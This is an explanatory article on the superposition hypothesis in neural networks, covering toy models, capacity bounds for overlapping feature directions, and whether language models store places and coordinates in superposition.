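# Superposition in neural networks, and whether language models store geographic knowledge that way

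## What the superposition hypothesis claims

Superposition is a way for a neural network to represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions. The network gives each property a direction in a space of numbers and lets the directions overlap. The superposition hypothesis is that trained networks, including language models, do this. Researchers proposed it to explain why single units often respond to several unrelated things. If it is right, nobody can list what a network has learned by examining its units one at a time.

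The hypothesis can be tested on geographic knowledge. A language model can complete sentences about which country Cardiff is in or which ocean is nearest to Lima, so its internal numbers must encode information about many places. It is harder to tell whether they encode it in overlapping directions, and no single test is conclusive.

### Activation vectors, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. Each number is a coordinate along one dimension, so a list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, which researchers call activation space.

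Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running activation vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds it back. This lets the vector at the token "Cardiff" pick up information that the word's spelling does not contain.

Part of each layer's computation happens in neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function, such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of the residual stream are dimensions but not neurons, because they don't pass through an activation function.

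### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this place is in Wales", but it is difficult to define more exactly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the standard reference on the subject, considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which lets in arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a network might discover for itself. The third counts properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper loosely adopts the third, but acknowledges that it is slightly circular. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) instead requires that a feature not break down into simpler independent factors. The choice of definition affects whether "in Cardiff"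 might be a feature of its own or just a latitude and a longitude.

A direction is a vector in activation space along which the network writes a feature and later layers read it. If feature *i* has the direction Wᵢ and takes the value xᵢ on some input, the activation vector is

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

Suppose the features are "in Wales", "is a city" and "is on a coast". A sentence about Cardiff gives all three a value near one, and the activation vector h is the sum of their three directions, plus contributions from any other features present. A later neuron can read a feature back by taking the dot product of h with the feature's direction, which takes a single step because it is a weighted sum. Elhage and colleagues give this as one reason to expect networks to use directions, because most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums. They add that only the step from feature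 values to activation vector is linear. Working out from raw text that a sentence concerns Wales is almost certainly nonlinear.

We have no reason to expect features to line up with the individual dimensions of the residual stream. If we apply any invertible matrix M to the residual stream vectors and its inverse to the weights that read them, the model behaves identically, but every dimension now represents something else. Neurons are different because the activation function acts on each of them separately, so a change of axes would alter the result. An architecture that makes a set of axes special in this way has a privileged basis, which gives features some reason to line up with single units, although they may not. It only makes sense to ask what one unit represents where the basis is privileged, so a finding that dimension 1,204 of the residual stream responds to Welsh towns would mean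 much less than the same finding about a neuron.

### More features than dimensions

Even where the basis is privileged, many neurons are hard to describe simply. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked that it was not responding to some subtle quality that cats and cars share. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature is called monosemantic.

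According to the superposition hypothesis, some neurons serve several features because the network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature cannot have its own. Elhage and colleagues define superposition more generally as representing more features than there are dimensions, so that the definition also covers the residual stream.

*Toy Models of Superposition* gives a formal criterion based on the matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions. Each entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two feature directions, and the representation exhibits superposition if WᵀW is not invertible. When WᵀW is invertible, the formula (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀh recovers every feature value exactly from the activation vector h, for any input. With *n* features in *m* dimensions, the rank of WᵀW cannot exceed *m*. If *n* is larger than *m*, WᵀW therefore has no inverse, and different combinations of feature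 values produce the same activation vector. The criterion assumes a correct list of features, because a feature that the network ignores adds a column of zeros to W, which makes WᵀW non-invertible even if no features overlap.

A network could represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at exactly right angles to one another, but the number that fit grows exponentially with *m* if the angles can differ slightly from ninety degrees. The overlap between directions causes interference, a false signal along one feature's direction when another feature is active. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that only a few of the possible features are active on any one input.

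*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), illustrates the trade-off with a small example. Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, represent Cardiff, Lima and Osaka. The dot product of any two is −½. If the input mentions only Cardiff, reading along the three directions gives 1 for Cardiff and −½ for each of the others. A ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, so the network recovers the input exactly, even though it stores three features in two dimensions. If Cardiff and Lima are both active, each reads ½ instead of 1. If all three are active at full strength, the vectors cancel, and no later computation can distinguish the result from an input that mentions no place at all. The scheme works as long as the inputs are sparse. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that they adopt such arrangements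 when features are sparse enough.

Shi and colleagues adopt a stricter definition from a 2026 paper by Prieto and colleagues. Every feature in the set must overlap at least one other, and a single decoder must be able to recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance. The second condition seems right for a claim about stored knowledge, because it excludes sets of directions from which neither researchers nor the rest of the network could recover anything.

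### Where the idea came from

The earliest work on superposition in artificial networks that Elhage and colleagues know of is about static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector based on the words it occurs with. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2018), Arora, Li and colleagues argued that the vector for a word with several meanings, such as "tie" (a garment, a drawn match or an act of fastening), is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors the separate senses would have had, with larger weights for more frequent senses. A 2016 version of the paper already used the phrase "linear superposition".

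To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into made-up words, trained vectors for these, and compared them with the predicted sums. With ten merged pairs and GloVe, a common type of embedding, the average cosine similarity was 0.91, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77. They then broke down the 300-dimensional vectors of real words into sums of at most five elements each from a shared stock of about 2,000. The stock therefore held far more directions than the vectors had dimensions, but each word used only a few. Language models are slightly different, because an activation vector changes with each sentence and should contain only what that sentence makes relevant, whereas the vector for "tie" permanently mixes all its senses.

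Gabriel Goh, in *Decoding The Thought Vector*, applied the idea to networks that compress an image into a vector and then produce a picture or a caption from it. He proposed that such a vector is a sparse sum of meaningful directions, and he recovered directions for things like sunglasses, lighting and facial hair. He left open whether the network really represents its data as sparse sums or whether they are only a good approximation. That doubt applies equally to the methods people now use on language models.

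Researchers who studied individual neurons kept finding polysemantic ones. Olah and colleagues used the term "superposition" for a network spreading one feature across several neurons, and they presumed that networks do this to make room for more features. This was a conjecture in 2020. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues published the first unambiguous demonstration that they knew of, using small networks whose features they had chosen themselves.

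### Four claims that need separate evidence

People often use "superposition" for any of four claims: features are directions, units are polysemantic, features outnumber dimensions, or overlap causes interference. Evidence for one of these claims may not settle whether the others are true.

The claim that features are directions gains support when a simple linear readout recovers a property from activation vectors, and more support when adding the direction to an activation vector changes the output in the expected way. A network could pass both tests without crowding its features, for example if it had ten features in 10,000 dimensions.

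Researchers observe polysemanticity by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron and looking at what they have in common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes this observation from its explanation. It cites an attempt to have GPT-4 describe the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2 in short phrases. The descriptions accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons. Superposition is one of several possible causes. Features at right angles to each other also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions do not line up with the neurons, and Bereska and Gavves mention noise during training, which can spread one feature over several neurons.

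To show that features outnumber dimensions, researchers must count the features the network represents, which may be far fewer than those in the world. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical environment with 10 million features and a model 10,000 dimensions wide that represents ten of them. Similarly, a long gazetteer doesn't show that a model represents many geographic features, nor does a long list of correct answers if the model produces them from a few shared quantities.

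Interference is the false signal that one feature adds to the reading of another when their directions overlap. If a layer has more feature directions than dimensions, at least one pair must overlap, but as Shi and colleagues point out, not every feature has to overlap another. Features may also overlap when the layer has dimensions to spare. The directions for Cardiff and Swansea, for example, might lie close together because the two cities have much in common, which would be a sensible way to store them. Overlap does not necessarily cause errors either. A later layer may avoid part of the false signal by reading a feature along a slightly different direction from the one on which the network wrote it, and an activation function may remove the rest. Evidence for interference therefore has to come from measuring one feature's reading, or the model's answers, while another feature switches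 on and off.

### Why places are a good test case

Elhage and colleagues say that superposition is hard to study in real models because nobody has a ground truth for what the features are. Geography partly provides one. Cardiff's latitude and longitude, its country and its distance from Swansea are all on record, so a researcher can check a proposed geographic feature against facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion of what a neuron represents. These facts describe the Earth, though, and a model may divide the Earth up in its own way.

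The numbers also favour superposition for geographic knowledge, since gazetteers list millions of places, while language models' activation vectors have thousands of dimensions. If a model kept a separate direction for each place it can answer questions about, it could run out of orthogonal directions on geography alone. Most of these places are also rare in text, and overlap should cause the least interference when features are rare. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about people with modest public profiles, themselves included, who presumably turn up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. A small town is probably about as rare. However, places do not come up independently. A text that mentions Swansea is more likely than most to mention Cardiff, so the most similar features may also be the ones most often active together.

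A model may, however, need very few directions for geography. Two numbers specify any point on the globe, so a model could store position along two directions that all places share. Testing for superposition therefore starts with working out when overlap is useful, then deciding what counts as one geographic feature and counting those features. The next step is to train a linear probe, a linear regression or classifier that learns to predict a property from activation vectors, to see whether it can read out coordinates. Researchers can then examine single neurons, since some may respond only to one region, and neurons for geographic regions have been reported in vision models. If the neurons respond to a mix of features, researchers can try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few active units of a much larger set. Those units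 are only candidate features until further checks confirm them.

Directions need to be confirmed before it is worth measuring how far they overlap, and whether they overlap more than geographical closeness would explain. The last test is to strengthen or remove the feature for one place inside the model and see whether the model's answers about other places change. Shi and colleagues arrange claims about features in a similar order, from "the activations carry this information" up to "this is how the network computes its answer", and they warn that success at one level does not establish the next. For example, a probe that places Cardiff within a few kilometres of its true position would not show whether the model ever uses that information, or whether Cardiff shares its direction with anything else.

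## When a network gains by overlapping its features

Whether a network does better with overlapping directions depends mostly on how many features are active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues showed this with a network small enough to analyse completely, and several papers from 2026 describe what changes in larger networks.

### The toy model

The toy model compresses a list of *n* feature values into an activation vector of *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then reconstructs the list from that vector.

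In the artificial training data, each feature value xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. In the basic version every feature has the same sparsity, and its value is independent of all the others. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, because some features of real data matter more for a task than others. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

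As before, the columns of W are the feature directions. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each of them, so the network reads each feature along the same direction on which it wrote it. The vector b holds one constant per feature, called a bias. Together with the ReLU, a negative bias removes weak false signals, while a positive one fills in the average value of a feature that the network doesn't represent. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the loss

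L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

which adds up the squared errors over all inputs and features, and counts errors on important features more heavily.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU. Whatever the sparsity, this linear network represents the most important features at right angles, one per dimension, and ignores the rest. With the ReLU, the solution depends on sparsity. In a network with five features and two dimensions, dense data gave the same result as the linear network: the two most important features had a dimension each and the other three were not represented. At 80% sparsity, the network represented four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. In a larger network with twenty features and five dimensions, the less important features were the first to share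 dimensions as sparsity rose.

### Why sparsity makes the difference

For the linear network, the loss behaves like a sum of two terms:

L ∼ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

Giving a feature a direction of length one removes its contribution to the first term, but any overlap with other directions adds to the second. Once the linear network has filled its dimensions, the second term always cancels the benefit of representing another feature.

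The ReLU changes the second term. When only one feature is active, negative overlaps cause no error, as with the three places in a plane, and a negative bias can also cancel small positive overlaps. Most errors then come from inputs with several active features, which are rare in sparse data.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Both features have importance 1, and each is active with probability p = 1 − S. If the network represents one feature and replaces the other with its average value, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. If it instead represents them in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], with biases of zero, the reconstruction is perfect unless both features are active. Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, so the expected loss is p²/3. Overlap is better whenever p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.1 its expected loss is about one-ninth as large. If the second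 feature has an importance of only 0.1, overlap is better only when p is below 0.16, because ignoring that feature adds less to the loss.

As p falls past the threshold, the best solution jumps directly from [1, 0] to [1, −1]. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. They trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and relative importance. The networks ignored the extra feature, overlapped it or gave it the whole dimension in roughly the same regions as calculated. One network can therefore contain some features that have their own dimension and others that share one.

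### Fractions of a dimension

To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. The numerator is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. The denominator measures how much all the features, including feature *i* itself, extend along its direction. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and a member of an antipodal pair scores ½.

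In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a geometric arrangement. Four directions in three dimensions form a tetrahedron, with a dimensionality of ¾ each. Three in a plane form a triangle, with ⅔ each. Features score ½ in antipodal pairs, ⅖ in pentagons, and ⅜ in square antiprisms, which fit eight directions into three dimensions. Several of these arrangements are solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how mutually repelling electrons would settle on a sphere. A network with many dimensions places small groups like these at right angles to each other, so features interfere only within their own group. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are partly a peculiarity of their toy model.

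The pentagon shows how overlap affects individual readings. Suppose five unit vectors in a plane, 72 degrees apart, represent Cardiff, Lima, Osaka, Nairobi and Perth, in that order. Neighbours have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309, and other pairs have cos 144° = −0.809. A bias of −0.309 exactly cancels the false signal between neighbours. If Cardiff alone is active with a value of 1, it reads 1 − 0.309 = 0.691 and the other four read 0. When more than one place is active, the readings are as follows.

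| Active places | Cardiff | Lima | Osaka | Nairobi | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cardiff and Lima | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cardiff and Osaka | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cardiff and Lima reinforce each other because they are neighbours, while Cardiff and Osaka suppress each other. When Cardiff and Osaka are both present, the value for each is 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU turns into 0. Lima lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, and the bias removes only half of that total. An input that mentions Cardiff and Osaka therefore gives the rest of the network the same signal as a faint mention of Lima.

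Trained networks partly correct for the bias by making the vectors longer. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, a single active place gives a reading of 1, but Cardiff and Osaka together then produce a false reading of 0.447 for Lima. Lengthening the vectors doesn't change the dimensionality of each place. For unit vectors the denominator is 1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)² = 2.5, so each place has 1/2.5 = 0.4 of a dimension, and the five together use two.

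This arrangement causes serious errors, but only rarely. If each of the five places is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, about 77% of inputs mention none of them, 20% mention one and 2% mention more. Elhage and colleagues found that a regular pentagon is the best solution at this density. They then made one of the five features rarer, and the other four moved into some of its space. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, two antipodal pairs replaced the pentagon and the rare feature no longer had a direction.

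### How many features fit

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a standard argument to calculate how many nearly perpendicular directions are guaranteed to fit in *m* dimensions. If every entry of each direction is +1/√m or −1/√m at random, the probability that two directions have an overlap (the absolute value of their dot product) larger than μ is at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). Adding this up over all pairs shows that *n* directions with every overlap below μ must exist as long as *n* is less than exp(mμ²/4). With 4,000 dimensions, this guarantees about 22,000 directions if the maximum overlap is 0.1, and more than 10¹⁷ if it is 0.2.

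In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) argues that the usual formula greatly understates how many directions a trained network can fit. Guha measured the angles between the input vectors for different tokens in dozens of open language models. In one group of models, mostly the wider ones, unrelated tokens had cosine similarities close to zero, with a cut-off for incidental similarity below 0.1. In the other group, the cut-off was above 0.2, and the vectors often shared a large component. Some overlap between tokens is inevitable because the vocabularies have more entries than the models have dimensions. However, random vectors would also be nearly at right angles, and Guha only hypothesizes that the findings extend from token vectors to features in general.

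The directions must fit, and the network must also be able to recover the feature values. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about reconstructing signals from few measurements, gives conditions under which this is possible. If at most k of the n feature values in x are non-zero, then for a suitable W, the correct x is the solution of Wx = h with the smallest sum of absolute values. This requires on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions, which grows very slowly with n.

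Choosing the smallest sum requires a search, but a neuron in the next layer can only take a weighted sum of h and apply its activation function. Garg and colleagues therefore separate two often conflated claims: that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, and that a weighted sum can read each feature back. They prove that reading features back linearly, to within a fixed error ε on every input with at most *k* active features, requires at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(n/k) dimensions, and that k² log n is enough. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the weighted sum does not remove this lower bound.

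The square comes from interference adding up. If *k* active features can all push a reading the same way, each may contribute at most ε/*k* to keep the total error within ε. The number of dimensions needed to keep overlaps below μ grows as 1/μ², so setting μ to ε/*k* makes it grow as *k*². Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of directions avoids this. They show that with too few dimensions, some feature's reading must respond noticeably to at least 2*k* others. At least *k* of those responses have the same sign, so an input that activates only *k* of these same-sign features pushes the reading beyond the permitted error.

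Such inputs may be very rare. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, requires only that the readings be correct with high probability when the directions are random and do not depend on which features are active. Some false signals are then positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, and k log n dimensions are enough for linear reading.

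The three requirements differ a lot in practice. Suppose there are a million features, the active ones have a value of 1, and every reading must be within 0.5 of its true value, which is enough to distinguish present from absent. The first row of the table below uses the formula 2k log(n/k) for the search method, an approximation that Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) quote in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* for typical inputs without noise. The second uses Vompa's bound with a 1% chance of failure and no other noise, and the third uses the construction from Garg and colleagues. All logarithms are natural.

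| Requirement | Dimensions needed for 10 active features | Active features that 4,000 dimensions allow |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery by search, typical inputs | about 230 | about 240 |
| Linear reading, typical inputs | about 1,530 | 26 |
| Linear reading, every possible input | about 22,100 | 4 |

The dimensions listed in the last two rows are sufficient, but a better arrangement might need fewer. Doubling the number of active features would double the requirement in the second row and quadruple it in the third. A language model with 4,000 dimensions could therefore hold a million features that are linearly readable on most inputs, but not all. However, *k* counts every active feature. In a sentence about Cardiff, that includes features for grammar, tone and subject, which share the 4,000 dimensions with geography.

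Vompa points out that transformers can in principle use several layers to carry out the step-by-step recovery methods of compressed sensing. If language models do this, they could pack features too densely for a linear probe to read or for most sparse autoencoders to separate.

### Large networks leave out the rarest features

The polygons come from networks in which only a few features are active. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same toy model with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active on each input, and varied the number of dimensions. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and the other of almost zero length, even though nothing in the data distinguished the features. Wider networks represented more features, and at a critical width every feature had a direction.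 Even below that width, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

The critical width grows roughly as k log(n/k), where *k* is now the average number of active features. The same formula appears in compressed sensing, but here it gives the width at which representing every feature lowers the loss. Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from missing features, so the loss grows in proportion to *k* and depends only weakly on width. Well above it, most of the loss comes from interference, and the loss grows roughly with the square of *k* and falls in inverse proportion to the width.

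Guo and colleagues also made some features more frequent than others. As they increased the width, the networks represented the most frequent features first and the rarest last. This qualifies the claim that rarity favours overlap. If all features are rare, few are active at once, so the network can represent many of them in overlapping directions. But a feature that is rare compared with the others contributes little to the loss, so a network too narrow to represent every feature achieves the lowest loss by leaving that one out.

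### Computing with overlapping features

A network would gain much less from overlap if it had to separate features before using them. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a network to compute the absolute value of each of its inputs. Without overlap this takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They gave the network 100 features and 40 neurons. On dense data each neuron served one feature, so the network handled only the most important ones. As sparsity increased, neurons began to serve several features, and when each feature was active on one input in a thousand, every neuron was highly polysemantic. At moderate sparsity many neurons had one main feature and weaker connections to others, so a researcher who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would have mistaken it for monosemantic.

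The network also limited the interference between features that shared a neuron. One neuron served two features with unequal input weights, such as 2 and −½, and compensated with output weights of ½ and 2. As a result, the first feature interfered strongly with the second but was barely affected by it. Another neuron then suppressed the second feature's output whenever the false signal would have been positive.

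Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study how a network can detect when two features are both present, a task closer to what a language model needs. For example, "Newport" and "Wales" together indicate a different city from "Newport" and "Rhode Island". A single neuron can detect one pair by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but using a separate neuron for every pair of 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons. In their construction, each neuron instead receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it activates only if at least two features in its subset are present. The network can then check for a particular pair by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both features. Other pairs also activate some of these neurons, but only a few when the inputs are sparse.

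The method still works when the inputs themselves overlap. For *m* features, the paper's abstract gives the number of neurons needed as roughly *m*^(2/3) and one of its theorems gives √*m*, both ignoring logarithmic factors. Either is far below the number of pairs. Hänni and colleagues also prove that wide enough networks with random weights make all the pairs linearly readable before any training, which suggests that training would not have to find a delicate solution. Their results hold for very large numbers of features that are either present or absent, so they don't establish how many combinations a particular model could compute.

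Li and colleagues calculate more exactly how many dimensions the stored vector needs if the directions are random and each combination has its own output unit. For a million features with ten active, their formulas give about 550 dimensions to read every feature correctly and about 1,370 to compute every pairwise combination correctly in one step. Combinations need more dimensions because one threshold has to separate the sum of the two weakest true readings from the sum of the strongest true reading and the strongest false one. Both dimension counts are rough because the formulas are exact only in the limit of many active features. The figure of 550 is lower than the 1,530 in the table because Vompa's bound is conservative.

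Errors come in clusters. All combinations that involve one feature use the same reading of it, so an unusually inaccurate reading can spoil many of them at once. In an extreme simulated case with an astronomically large number of features, all 4,096 sampled inputs gave entirely correct outputs, yet the average number of errors per input was about 10¹⁹, because the rare failures each caused an enormous number of errors. If a language model stores places in overlapping directions, its mistakes might also be uncommon but affect many facts about one place at once.

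### Predictions for places

None of these papers contains data on places, so what follows is inference from the theory. In the two-feature calculation above, overlapping a feature that is active once in a million inputs causes about a million times less error than ignoring it. If a language model has a separate direction for each of many rarely mentioned towns, we should therefore expect those directions to overlap. The findings of Guo and colleagues suggest that villages mentioned too rarely to justify the interference will have no direction at all.

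If a model stores latitude as a number along one direction that all places share, it uses that direction whenever a text concerns any place, so the direction is far less sparse than one for Swansea. Latitude is also useful for more predictions, so by the logic of the toy model it should have more of a dimension to itself. A model could easily store position in nearly separate dimensions and the identities of individual towns in overlapping ones.

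Overlap causes more error when a sentence names several places, because each place adds a false signal to the readings of the others. If the directions are random, these signals partly cancel, and according to Li and colleagues their typical total is about √(k/m) for k places in m dimensions. In 4,000 dimensions, this is 0.027 for three places and 0.07 for a list of twenty capitals, compared with a true reading of 1. A transformer also keeps a separate activation vector for each token, so the places in a list may not all be active at full strength in the same vector. If an experiment names two cities and looks for a false trace of a third, the trace should therefore be very faint, unless the directions overlap more than random ones would.

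Language models may well store geographic knowledge in superposition, but the main results of the toy model assume that features are active independently of one another, and features for places such as Cardiff and Swansea are not. Elhage and colleagues also ran some small experiments with correlated features. These tended to take directions at right angles when there was room, and otherwise to lie side by side, but the researchers say they are far from a complete theory.

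Correlation also affects the capacity figures, because Vompa's bound assumes that features' directions are unrelated to which features are active. If neighbouring towns have similar directions, a sentence about South Wales activates several similar directions at once. Interference then grows in proportion to the number of places instead of its square root, which is closer to the last row of the table than to the second. Such interference can also help. Vompa mentions that features which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions and make each other easier to read. Similarly, a faint false reading for Cardiff in a text about Swansea might improve a model's predictions, since Cardiff is quite likely to come up next. The same false reading would do more harm in a text that compares Swansea with Osaka.

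## Deciding what counts as a geographic feature, and counting them

Whether a model has more geographic features than dimensions depends on what we count as a feature. Elhage and colleagues remark that a representation can be linear under one choice of features and not under another, and the same is true of superposition. Plausible lists of geographic features range from two or three entries to tens of thousands.

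### Candidate features

Describing a position takes either two numbers, latitude and longitude, or three coordinates measured from the centre of the Earth. Longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific. The three coordinates change smoothly everywhere, so a model that covers the whole globe might use them instead.

There are a few hundred countries. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2026), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, cite earlier work that covered 249 countries and territories and 3,527 cities. There are thousands of regions, since the United States alone has more than 3,000 counties. Some regions, like southern Italy, have no official boundary. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) compiled 39,585 named places from around the world for *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, all with at least 5,000 Wikipedia page views over three years, and a separate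 list of 19,838 in New York City. Attributes such as "port" or "large city" apply to many places, and nobody has a complete list of such attributes.

Even with these lists, the total depends on whether we count names or places. Italy, for example, has 77 places called San Lorenzo. A model might represent one of them by combining a feature for the name with a feature for the province.

A model could also divide the Earth in a way that matches no gazetteer. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that language models use a mesh of reference points at several scales and represent each place as a weighted sum of the nearest points at each scale. The number of features would depend on how far apart the points are. Covering the Earth's land would take about 600 points spaced 500 kilometres apart, or about 60,000 spaced 50 kilometres apart.

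### Presence codes and value codes

These candidates differ in kind as well as number. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes presence-coding features from value-coding ones. A presence code has a separate direction for each discrete item, such as a city. A linear classifier can read it by computing a score wₖ·h + bₖ for each item *k* and choosing the highest. A value code uses one direction for a number that applies to every item, such as latitude, and a linear regression w·h + b recovers that number.

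The size of a feature means something different in a presence code than in a value code. If we double the value along a presence direction for Cairo, the text is more strongly about Cairo. If we double Cairo's latitude of 30 degrees, we get roughly the latitude of Helsinki. A presence code can also represent Cairo and Helsinki together by adding their directions, whereas adding their latitudes gives 90 degrees, the North Pole. Prieto and colleagues suggest that value codes may therefore be an exception to the idea that features add and scale like vectors.

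Both definitions concern what a linear readout can recover, and the same activation vectors can satisfy both. Gurnee and Tegmark give the example of a model that has only a presence code for countries, with nearly perpendicular directions. A probe can still predict latitude by adding up the country directions, each multiplied by the latitude of that country's centre. It gives every Welsh town the latitude of the United Kingdom's centre, which is roughly right on the scale of a world map, even though the model has no latitude feature.

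The reverse is also possible. Suppose a model stores only three coordinates for each place, which form a unit vector from the centre of the Earth. If we take the dot product of each place's vector with Cardiff's, Cardiff scores 1 and every other place scores less, so a threshold just below 1 picks out Cardiff. This works in principle, but Swansea, about 55 kilometres away, scores 0.99996, so a later neuron would need very high precision to tell the two apart.

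If we count cities as the features of this globe, it has thousands of overlapping directions in three dimensions, and WᵀW is not invertible. If we count coordinates instead, it has three perpendicular directions and no superposition. To choose between these descriptions, we need to know which quantities the network uses in its computations.

### A map without superposition

Prieto and colleagues investigated this in a small network where they could check the answer. They trained it to classify the direction from one of the 1,000 most populous US cities to another as one of eight compass points, such as north-west from Denver to Seattle. Each city had its own vector, which training could adjust freely. The network joined the two cities' vectors and passed them through one hidden layer of 200 ReLU neurons. The paper gives the number of dimensions in each city's vector as both 200 and 50, but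 either is far below 1,000, so a presence code for all the cities would have had to overlap.

They then trained a linear probe to predict the coordinates of some of the cities from their vectors and tested it on the others. On average, the probe accounted for 98% of the variation in the held-out cities' coordinates (R² = 0.98). It would not have done so if the cities' directions were unrelated, because the directions of the training cities would have contained no information about the rest.

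To find out whether the network used the coordinates, the researchers removed parts of the city vectors and measured its accuracy again.

| Part of the city vectors kept | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 0.05 |
| Only the coordinate subspace | 93.2% | 0.29 |
| Everything except the coordinates | 22.4% | 6.39 |

With only the coordinates, the network kept most of its accuracy, even though this meant discarding over 90% of the dimensions. The other dimensions do contribute something, since accuracy fell by almost five percentage points without them. Without the coordinates, the network did worse than its accuracy alone suggests. Its loss was 6.39, while giving all eight directions equal probability would produce a loss of ln 8, about 2.08, so the network was often confidently wrong.

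The map needs no superposition because it consists of two features, longitude and latitude. Each city's vector is approximately its longitude times one direction plus its latitude times another, and two directions fit easily into 50 dimensions without overlapping. Measured from the middle of the map, the vectors for Seattle and Portland point almost the same way because both cities are in the north-west. This similarity encodes their location and doesn't cause false signals. A neuron can compute whether Seattle is north of Denver just by subtracting one latitude from the other.

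Correlations in the data can't explain the map either, because no pair of cities appeared more than once across training and validation. In ordinary language, some words do often occur together, and the same paper shows that such words can form meaningful shapes through overlap alone. A map inside a language model could therefore come from coordinates or from texts' tendency to mention neighbouring cities together.

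The researchers designed the task to reward knowing coordinates. Coordinates sometimes help a language model predict the next word, for instance in a text about the distance between two towns, but so does other knowledge, such as which river runs through Cardiff. The experiment shows that a network can form an accurate map without superposition, but not how common this is in language models.

### Composition and superposition

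Like value codes, attributes can represent many places with a few shared features. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) calls this use of attributes composition and explains how it differs from superposition. His example, coloured shapes, comes from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, but the argument also applies to places.

Suppose a network has to distinguish four types of place (villages, market towns, ports and capitals) in each of four countries (Wales, Peru, Japan and Kenya), which makes sixteen combinations. It could use sixteen units, one for each combination, such as "Peruvian port". It could use composition, with one unit for each country and one for each type, and activate two of these eight units at a time. Or it could use only four units and give each combination its own on-off pattern, since four units have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Olah describes this as maximal superposition.

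The sixteen-unit code is wasteful but flexible, because a later neuron can respond to Welsh ports and Peruvian villages but not to Welsh villages and Peruvian ports. No single neuron can do this with the eight-unit code. Each pair contains Wales, Peru, port and village once, so a weighted sum gives both pairs the same total. With four units, a weighted sum can't pick out most countries or types at all, and the network can't represent two places at once. Olah also warns that a linear probe would find "red" in a code with one unit per coloured shape, even though that code has no feature for red. The latitude probe built from countries is similar.

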